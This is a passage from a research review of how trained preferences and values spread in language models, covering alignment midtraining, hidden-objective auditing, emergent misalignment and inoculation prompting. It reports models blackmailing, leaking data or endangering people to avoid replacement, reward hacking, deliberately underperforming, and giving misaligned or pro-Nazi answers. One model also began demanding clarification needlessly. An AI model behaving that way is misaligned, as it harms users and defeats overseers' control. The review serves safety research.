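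The looped model faced a harder test here than in the previous experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The training data never used an item from the second world as a bridge, and it included only two to four two-hop examples for each fact in the first world, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' work.

Zhang and Chen then built a looped model, called Baton, that turns the bridge item back into the form of an input word before the second pass. When they trained the best version on every word, its average accuracy peaked at 78% but had fallen to 49% by the end of training. The model still recalled all the single facts and usually still found the bridge item, but it had become worse at the second step. A model can therefore lose the ability to join facts without forgetting them, and a single test at the end of training would not show that it ever had the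 ability.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, written in ordinary English. Each person had a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the pretraining text also included joined statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about part of this group and tested them on the rest of that group. In the best condition, the models answered 76% correctly. For people who had never appeared in joined statements, accuracy was 1–2% in every condition, although the models had learned most of their single facts in the better conditions.

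Accuracy also depended on whether the joined statements included the friend's name. It rose to 54% when they left the name out but stayed at 2% when they included it. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for joining facts. If so, a model may learn from reading about many real firms that a firm suffers from its sponsorships, yet fail to apply this to Veldan.

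Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put all the necessary facts in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall any. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of those other people's birth years. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens, and almost all of them scored close to that rate. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. These models had not gone through post-training, so the results are weak evidence about finished assistants. Still, models can fail to join facts even when the facts are in the prompt, so storage is not the only obstacle.

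### Links that work in one direction

A model trained on "A is B" also often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. This is called the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues that showed it in models fine-tuned on invented facts, and other work that found it in models pretrained on natural and artificial text. It likely happens because training on "Russ is married to Hay" makes "Hay" more probable after "Russ" but doesn't directly make "Russ" more probable after "Hay". Pigeons can fail tests of symmetry for other reasons, such as where the pictures appear on a display.

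The reversal curse has been shown mostly in earlier models. A newer model could still have it and score well on questions about famous people, because pretraining text usually states well-known facts in both orders. A fair test needs invented facts, or rare ones that the model has seen in only one order.

"Veldan sponsors the festival" teaches the model to expect the festival after the firm, which a chain requires when someone asks about Veldan. "The festival's sponsor is Veldan" teaches it to expect the firm after the festival, which mediated learning requires. A developer who wants to allow both chaining and mediated learning should include both word orders.

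### What larger models can do

Results from small models do not show the limits of larger ones, at least for facts learned in pretraining. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. Together, the models answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions right. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge item, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

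Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models joined the facts 80% of the time when the item linking them was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An average score can therefore mislead, because a model may join facts well in one subject area and badly in another.

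*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested several generations of large models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

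The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more text to compute over before it answers. Without them, the two-hop scores were 17% for Opus 4 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so any response that showed it counted as wrong. Some reasoning may have stayed hidden, and Greenblatt estimates the chance that this greatly inflated the result at just under 10%.

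OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each one at least 20 times, with no written reasoning. For one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions lengthened the chain by describing Belgrade indirectly.

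| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The set of questions is small and informal, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. Astra's accuracy still fell as the number of hops grew, as expected if each added hop could fail.

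Subramani suspects that a looped design gives Astra this ability, which would fit the experiments on small looped models. But Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and...* describes reports about Astra's architecture as rumours, so the link is speculative. These tests also used facts that the models already knew. They make a chain through familiar facts much more plausible in current models, but they don't show how well such a model would join two facts learned only in fine-tuning.

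### Descriptions that shape later behaviour

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws on information from its training that the prompt doesn't contain. In the Pangolin experiment, a model inferred a chatbot's behaviour from its name. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) asked whether models could also infer the name from the behaviour. This is a form of abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation.

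The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross always answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in one of these styles, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it also did so 49% of the time when shown no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

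A second experiment tested more directly how training on one thing affects another. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds, using answers with an increasing share of words that began with vowels. The model previously trained on the chatbot descriptions used vowel-initial words about half the time after four rounds, while an ordinary copy took seven rounds to reach that level. The descriptions had apparently made the behaviour easier to train.

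The descriptions may not have affected behaviour through the name, however. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often at first, but by the sixth round it did so less often than before the rounds began, even though the behaviour persisted. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost what it learned in the earlier training. The comparison is also weak because the ordinary copy had no earlier fine-tuning, and the descriptions also shortened the other model's replies. A copy trained on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have been a better control.

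Imran and colleagues propose two possible mechanisms. The model might reason in hidden steps, first from the replies to a description, then from the description to a name. Or training might have made the name and the description so similar inside the model that activating one activates the other. They suggest that only the first mechanism would let the model answer a further question, such as whether it is named after an amphibian. The second is closer to the overlap account than to a chain.

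Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an even simpler explanation for related results. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either risky or safe options without labelling the options as such, and the model could then describe its own attitude to risk. In another, the model learned the distances from a code-named city to other cities and worked out which city the code name referred to. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights at a single layer, so they could measure exactly what the fine-tuning contributed to the activations.

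In most of the tasks, the contribution pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers extracted this direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector, which reproduced part of the effect. Vectors they trained directly often worked as well as fine-tuning. In the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the extracted direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general concept of risk, and that training pushed its activations towards one end of it. Every answer that depends on the concept would then change together, without the model having to join separate facts.

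The study did not test described chatbots, so it does not directly explain the Axolotl result. For the city task, the directly trained vector applied only to the code name, which is more like learning what a name refers to than a general change of attitude. Retraining produced noticeably different vectors for the same task, so there may be no single direction for each concept.

A fixed vector could affect Veldan and its rival differently, because its effects can depend on the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model take risks only if a trigger phrase was present. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, although they added the same vector every time. A vector that makes the model more critical in general might likewise affect Veldan more than its rival for reasons unrelated to the festival, such as the sound of the name. Making the rival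 the sponsor in half the trained copies would guard against this, because only an effect of the sponsorship should then shift to the rival in those copies.

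## Experiments that teach a model a link and then a preference

In sensory preconditioning, an animal learns that two neutral signals go together before either has any value. Developers train language models in roughly the same order. Pretraining teaches a model many links, and fine-tuning later makes the model favour or avoid a few things. If the chain account is right, a preference learned in fine-tuning could spread to anything that pretraining linked to the preferred thing.

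The parallel with animal experiments is imperfect because pretraining text is full of judgements. A rat has no reason to care about a tone or a light when it first experiences them together, but a model that reads about a festival and its sponsor usually also reads what people thought of them. Researchers can get closer to the animal experiment by writing the linking texts themselves and training a model on these synthetic documents before fine-tuning, a stage they call midtraining. These experiments come closest to a direct test of chaining in language models. They could have failed, since small models often fail to join two facts they learned separately.

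### One taste in cheese, two explanations

A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specs for a model with particular tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributes these tastes to a liking for things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other to a liking for things associated with American culture.

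The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about the affordability spec and another on documents about the America spec. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on chats that expressed the cheese preferences, which were consistent with either spec.

The tests covered subjects other than cheese. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, literature, transport and fashion, while the America copy agreed more with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese training can't explain the difference between the copies, because it was the same for both. A single unusual run is also unlikely to explain it, because Li, Wichers and colleagues averaged their results over four training runs with different random seeds.

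To test whether the documents were enough on their own, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and some general instruction data, but no cheese chats. These copies showed the values less strongly than copies trained on both the documents and the chats. The copies without cheese chats correspond to the rats that experienced the sound and the light together but received the shock separately.

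A full test needs four versions of a model, with and without the documents and with and without the cheese training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made all four versions from each of six models and calculated:

interaction = (T with both − T with cheese training only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

T is how strongly a version of the model shows the value. The first bracket is the documents' effect on T with the cheese training, and the second is their effect without it. If reading about America increases a model's preference for America independently of the cheese training, the brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. If the cheese training makes the documents more effective, the interaction is positive. In the table, an asterisk marks a clearly positive result.

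| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043 (borderline) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, but only Granite has a clear effect for both values. A positive interaction does not always mean that a liking for cheese has spread. OLMo was more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese data. Its interaction is positive only because the cheese training lowered its pro-American score more without the documents than with them.

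Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, so their findings don't overturn the results from four seeds. But their findings suggest the effect is small at this scale and depends heavily on the model.

The content of the documents is a bigger problem for the chain account, in which the model connects cream cheese to affordability through the documents and affordability to an inexpensive car through pretraining. The documents also describe a model that values affordability, and they present its taste in cheese as an example. On the persona account, the cheese chats are therefore evidence that the Assistant is the character in the documents, and its other preferences follow from the description.

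A closer match to sensory preconditioning would use documents that mention only the price of cream cheese, not what anyone thinks of cheap things. If a model trained to like cream cheese then came to prefer cheap cars, and a copy trained to dislike it came to prefer expensive ones, the cause could not be an explanation given in the documents.

### Habits the model has only read about

Reward models, which score a language model's answers, can reward features that people don't want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents describing such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents.

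Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and its data. The documents described 52 biases, such as a fondness for needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour answers that exploited more of these biases. They held out five biases by removing every training example in which any of them appeared or could have appeared.

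After the preference training, the model also exploited the five untrained biases more often. A chain could explain this. Adding decimal places earns a better score, which gives value to whatever reward models rate highly, and the documents link film recommendations to high ratings from reward models too. In this chain, those high ratings are the bridge item. This experiment supports a chain better than the cheese experiment does, because its documents are mainly about what reward models rate highly and not about the Assistant's own values.

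The result could have other explanations. Most of the habits are unnecessary additions to an otherwise ordinary answer, so preference training might have made the model more likely to add any flourish described in its recent training documents, whether or not reward models score it highly. Documents about equally odd habits that reward models score poorly would help test this.

The researchers had the model itself write the answers in the training pairs, using different instructions to make it please reward models to different degrees. They removed every example of the untrained habits, but faint traces of the instructions in the answers could also have spread those habits, as in subliminal learning.

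The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers, the model did not extend its behaviour to the untrained biases. Comparing good and bad answers may help a model learn what the good ones have in common, though the experiment does not show this directly.

Researchers have also tried the opposite order, which corresponds to second-order conditioning. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* follows up on the experiments in which Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models what their grader preferred. It describes models that the researchers first trained to value a grader and then trained on documents about what the grader and other parties liked. The documents stated only these preferences and gave no examples of how a model should behave. The models' later choices showed whose preferences the earlier training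 had taught them to put first.

This is good evidence that a value can reach a new thing through a link, but it is less clear that the new thing gains any value of its own. A model that acts to get its grader's approval can recall what the grader likes and provide it without valuing it for its own sake, much as a preconditioned rat seems to respond to a sound because of what it currently expects from the light.

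The method also has practical weaknesses. With too little document training, models could answer a direct question about the grader's tastes but did not recall them while working on a task. When both kinds of training changed the same set of added weights, the document training could erase the value the model had learned earlier. The documents also sometimes taught the wrong lesson. Researchers taught one model, Kimi K2.5, that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too highly on a test. The model sometimes concluded that developers had already done so and that it could no longer do well, so it deliberately did badly.

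### Rules that spread weakly or disappear

The results for rules are less promising than those for the biases of reward models. Baines and colleagues invented a charter for assigning trading crews to voyages, with seven rules that could determine the choice. The documents included all seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised how often the models followed the other two rules, from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

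Part of that increase came from imitation. Many of the documents showed a dispatcher working through a case. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions of the same length, the increase shrank in both models.

Another experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4, with unusual rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. The models first trained on documents describing the rules, then on fine-tuning examples that demonstrated four of them and left out four others. Fine-tuning made the models follow the four omitted rules less often. In GLM-4.5-Air, the rate fell from 75% after the documents to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples. In the smallest model, it fell from 48% to 9%.

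These rates should have risen if value had passed from the demonstrated rules to the language as a whole, and then to its other rules. The models may just have learned to write programs that looked like the examples, none of which used the missing rules. Following a programming rule is also more of a habit than a value, so the result is better evidence about how narrowly fine-tuning can work than about how likes and dislikes spread.

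### A word with no earlier meaning

The words in most documents already have meanings from pretraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary. The token got its entire meaning from synthetic documents, which described AI systems that may behave badly for research purposes in a quarantine mode but behave well everywhere else.

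The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then fine-tuned it on over 18,000 examples of dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, using a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine mode. This kind of fine-tuning normally causes emergent misalignment. They then tested the model without the new token.

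| Test | Same prompt, no documents | Documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 49% | 21% |
| Other kinds of misbehaviour | 41% | 17% |

A link learned only from documents can thus change how far a later lesson spreads. The system prompt alone did not reduce the harm, although the comparison is imperfect because the model trained without the documents processed the new word as several ordinary tokens. Harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as dangerous advice being written in German or in the style of Shakespeare, still spread to the model's other answers to some extent.

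The result did not hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the new token. Like the cheese documents, the quarantine documents stated the conclusion the researchers wanted the model to draw, namely that bad behaviour in this mode reveals nothing about how an AI behaves outside it. The persona account can explain the reduction without a chain, because the documents make dangerous advice in quarantine mode poor evidence of a bad character.

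### Sports teams and politics

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, relied on links that a model should already have from pretraining. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples, and every example paired the same question about a favourite team with a team's name. Many Americans associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, so Terry predicted that the two copies would move in opposite political directions.

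Terry preregistered nine questions on which the models rated their support, from 0 to 9, for topics such as gay marriage, abortion, immigration and each of the main political parties. Before fine-tuning, the model put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions. Afterwards, both copies gave more varied and sometimes extreme answers. For example, both occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, while the original model almost always rated it at 9.

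The prediction failed. The coastal and Southern copies answered most questions similarly, and neither became clearly more liberal or conservative. For instance, both became more supportive of the constitutional right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, but also supported abortion.

The Southern and coastal copies showed the same increase in support for gun rights, so the region of the teams can't have caused it. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, the increase would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

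Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions. The original model usually denied having any, while every training example gave a blunt answer to a question about personal taste. The copies had also become less coherent, which is another possible explanation. When Terry asked the coastal copy why it had rated its support for abortion at 9, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Both explanations involve unspecific disturbance.

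The failure is only weak evidence against chains in general. A question about gay marriage mentions neither the South nor sport, so the model would have to connect the issue to a region and then the region to its teams. Links that work in only one direction could prevent this. Some states, such as Florida, are both coastal and Southern, so the two sets of teams may have differed less than their labels suggest. The model could also have learned the team names as answers to one particular question, without coming to favour either region.

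Models often learn a preference for a superficial feature when a deeper value would explain the same choices equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed nine models series of choices by an imaginary user. In each series, the options the user chose consistently combined one value with one superficial feature. For example, the user might choose options that combined avoiding harm with formal language over options that combined justice with informal language. The test question then swapped the pairings, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style.

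On average, the models predicted in only 30% of cases that the user would follow the value. Guessing would give 50%, and every model scored below that. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised their scores a little, but they stayed below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

These models learned from examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights, and they were predicting someone else's choices. Fine-tuning might work differently. But if it has the same bias, examples of a preference will often spread a style or a list of names unless something else in training indicates the reason for the preference. The cheese documents may have worked because they supplied that reason.

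### Reasons, examples and behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested their method on more serious behaviour. Each model acted as an email agent at a company and received messages indicating that the company might replace it. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The documents for this experiment discussed, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning used simple conversations, with no emails or tools. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

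| Model | Original | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Using the documents alone was far less effective than the combined approach. But with enough conversations, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents as with them, bringing the rate close to zero in both cases.

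A chain is not needed to explain the spread from conversations to actions, because the documents addressed self-preservation directly and the model had already read how to think about the situation in the test. Explaining the reasons for the rules did help the model apply them correctly. Versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on documents with bare rules misused their safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. The rate was 12% with more detailed rules and 2% when the documents explained the values behind the rules.

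*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from training Anthropic's models on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

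A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did just as well. These conversations resembled the tests far less than the earlier examples did, which is hard to explain under the overlap account if similarity means similar situations. A supporter of that account could reply that the reasoning in the advice resembles the reasoning the tests require, but would then have to measure that resemblance before seeing the results.

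Kutasov and colleagues also used stories about AI systems that behave well, along with synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Together, the stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers expected a detailed picture of Claude's character to help because later training on some of its traits could then bring out the rest. They compare this to the hidden-objectives experiment. Their explanation is a version of the persona account in which a text describes the persona in advance.

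After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model can evidently learn that Claude has a certain value without fully adopting it. In the chain from the documents to the model's behaviour, the weak link may be the one between the name "Claude" and the model itself.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar gap when it adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions trained on documents could list the traits the documents described but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better. Fine-tuning on chats that demonstrated the traits improved results on all four safety tests, and document training improved results on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the chats.

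The team also caused a side effect of its own when it tried to teach the model good judgement about when to act alone. In the training examples, the model asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The habit spread because it was too common in the dataset, not because the model linked arithmetic with vagueness.

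### Whether the effects last

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose good actions, a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose bad ones, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three copies reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

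On multiple-choice questions close to the content of the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in earlier research. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well. Both did at least as well as the copy without documents. When the copies worked as agents, their average results did not differ significantly.

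As in the sports-team study, an improvement that appears equally in both copies can't come from the good example. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent. The researchers did not then train a preference linked to the stories, so the result is mainly about whether an example set in a story survives later training.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the model had learned from the documents, while OpenAI's did not. They also used different documents and models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

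Baines and colleagues tested how much opposition a taught value can withstand. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the trading charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose profit 92% of the time after the profit documents. This repeats the basic cheese result in an invented world, where pretraining offers little help.

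The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite aim. The model trained on the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit only 46% of the time. So a few unambiguous examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining. In their version of the email-agent experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning conversations with harmful ones raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. The rate without the documents was 65%, so the documents still gave some protection.

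The change in the dispatchers did not show in conversation. Two charter-trained models, one with the conflicting examples and one without, discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often, but one usually followed it and the other rarely did. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model trained on the charter documents sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

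## Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour

The experiments with synthetic documents supplied a link and then looked for its effects. Most research on spread instead begins by fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of answer. Researchers then ask the model about other subjects and try to explain what changed. These experiments are a weaker test of the chain account because researchers don't control the links. But they have produced some of the strangest side effects, which any account of spread has to explain.

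### Insecure code

Most of this work is modelled on the insecure-code study by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python programs. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for if it had one wish.

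*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it praised Nazis and lied about facts. Affected models scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

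Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned two sets of models for comparison. One set learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code as before, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. However, Domingues and colleagues found that the secure dataset shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure one, so the first comparison changes the prompts as well as the security of the code.

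The teaching control is more informative because the model learns to produce exactly the same answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code at similar rates to models trained on the original version, so a learned habit of writing insecure code is not enough to cause the wider harm. This is evidence against the simplest chain, in which the model comes to favour insecure code and then whatever it links with insecure code, such as crime. The result fits the persona account better, because the request gives an innocent reason for writing flawed code. The overlap account could also explain it if mentioning a class changes the gradients enough.

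The same control would be useful in the Veldan example. Developers could have the user request a hostile review of the festival as a writing exercise. If the model then criticised the festival unprompted but its view of Veldan stayed the same, the claim of a chain would be hard to defend. If it criticised the festival only when asked for an exercise, the experiment would show little, because the model would not have come to value the festival less.

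Dubiński and colleagues later trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching version, and almost none of the models' answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when the researchers put each question inside a short note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the note said the answer would contain no intentional errors. One model, asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a similar effect from the single sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the original model.

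The legitimate reason therefore did not prevent all of the spread in GPT-4.1, and some of the spread appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. With the note about a class, the rate in GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the original finding is better supported in that model, where Betley and colleagues first reported it.

### Bad advice

Insecure code is an awkward training set for studying how learned values spread, because some models fine-tuned on it answer ordinary questions with more code, and many hardly change on the standard questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on insecure code, and the average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0%.

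Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) therefore built datasets of bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Such datasets induce misalignment more consistently, and the result is easier to interpret because the training answers are ordinary prose, like the test answers. Domingues and colleagues describe the effect as robust across model families and sizes. It appears even when researchers freeze the original weights and train only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest standard kind of added weights. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, a dataset of bad financial advice led to misaligned answers to 18% of the original questions on average.

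*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn to give bad advice on a single subject, such as money, but that a general solution, in which the misalignment extends to other subjects, is more stable and more efficient. That could explain why training so often produces the general solution. If so, misalignment could spread from finance to medicine without any particular association between the two, because a general change that fits the training data would be enough.

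### Permission to cheat

No developer would deliberately train a product on the datasets of code and advice. Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point because it can arise by accident. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that when models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on the company's real training tasks, emergent misalignment followed. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) also found emergent misalignment in models trained to game the scoring of harmless tasks.

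MacDiarmid and colleagues then used inoculation prompting, in this case by presenting the hacking as acceptable during training. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the emergent misalignment. The result extends the finding from the teaching control, which used fine-tuning on written examples, to reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since used the method in training its own models.

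The persona account predicts this reduction, but so does a simpler explanation. The inoculated model sees an extra sentence in every training prompt and is tested without it, so it may have learned to misbehave only when the sentence is present. If so, any fixed sentence might work as well, whatever its meaning. Irrelevant sentences do reduce the spread in some experiments, though not in all. A fair comparison needs a second model that is trained with an irrelevant sentence and also tested without it.

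Dubiński and colleagues looked for this kind of misbehaviour, which they call conditional misalignment, after several treatments that seem to remove misalignment. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, with and without a reminder of the training data.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
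| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the reminder was an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program. Mixing in a little harmless chat almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts, but much of it remained on prompts that included the reminder. Training on harmless chat afterwards worked much better but did not remove the misalignment completely.

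The researchers also created a dataset of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

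These questions are closer to the training data than the ordinary versions, so the overlap account predicts the difference. The persona account can also explain the difference if a model can learn a separate character for a particular setting, which Dubiński and colleagues think likely. A chain is also possible, since the question about the maritime industry doesn't mention fish but may evoke them. The experiment can't distinguish a learned link between the sea and fish from similar representations of the two.

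Inoculation prompting also left conditional misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about its supposed tastes and life, all of which matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same format as those facts, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this answer in most runs, but restoring the instruction during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

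An instruction with the opposite meaning brought the behaviour back, which should not have happened if the original instruction had worked only by excusing the behaviour. The model had evidently learned to respond to the wording. However, results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run unless the test prompt was very similar to it.

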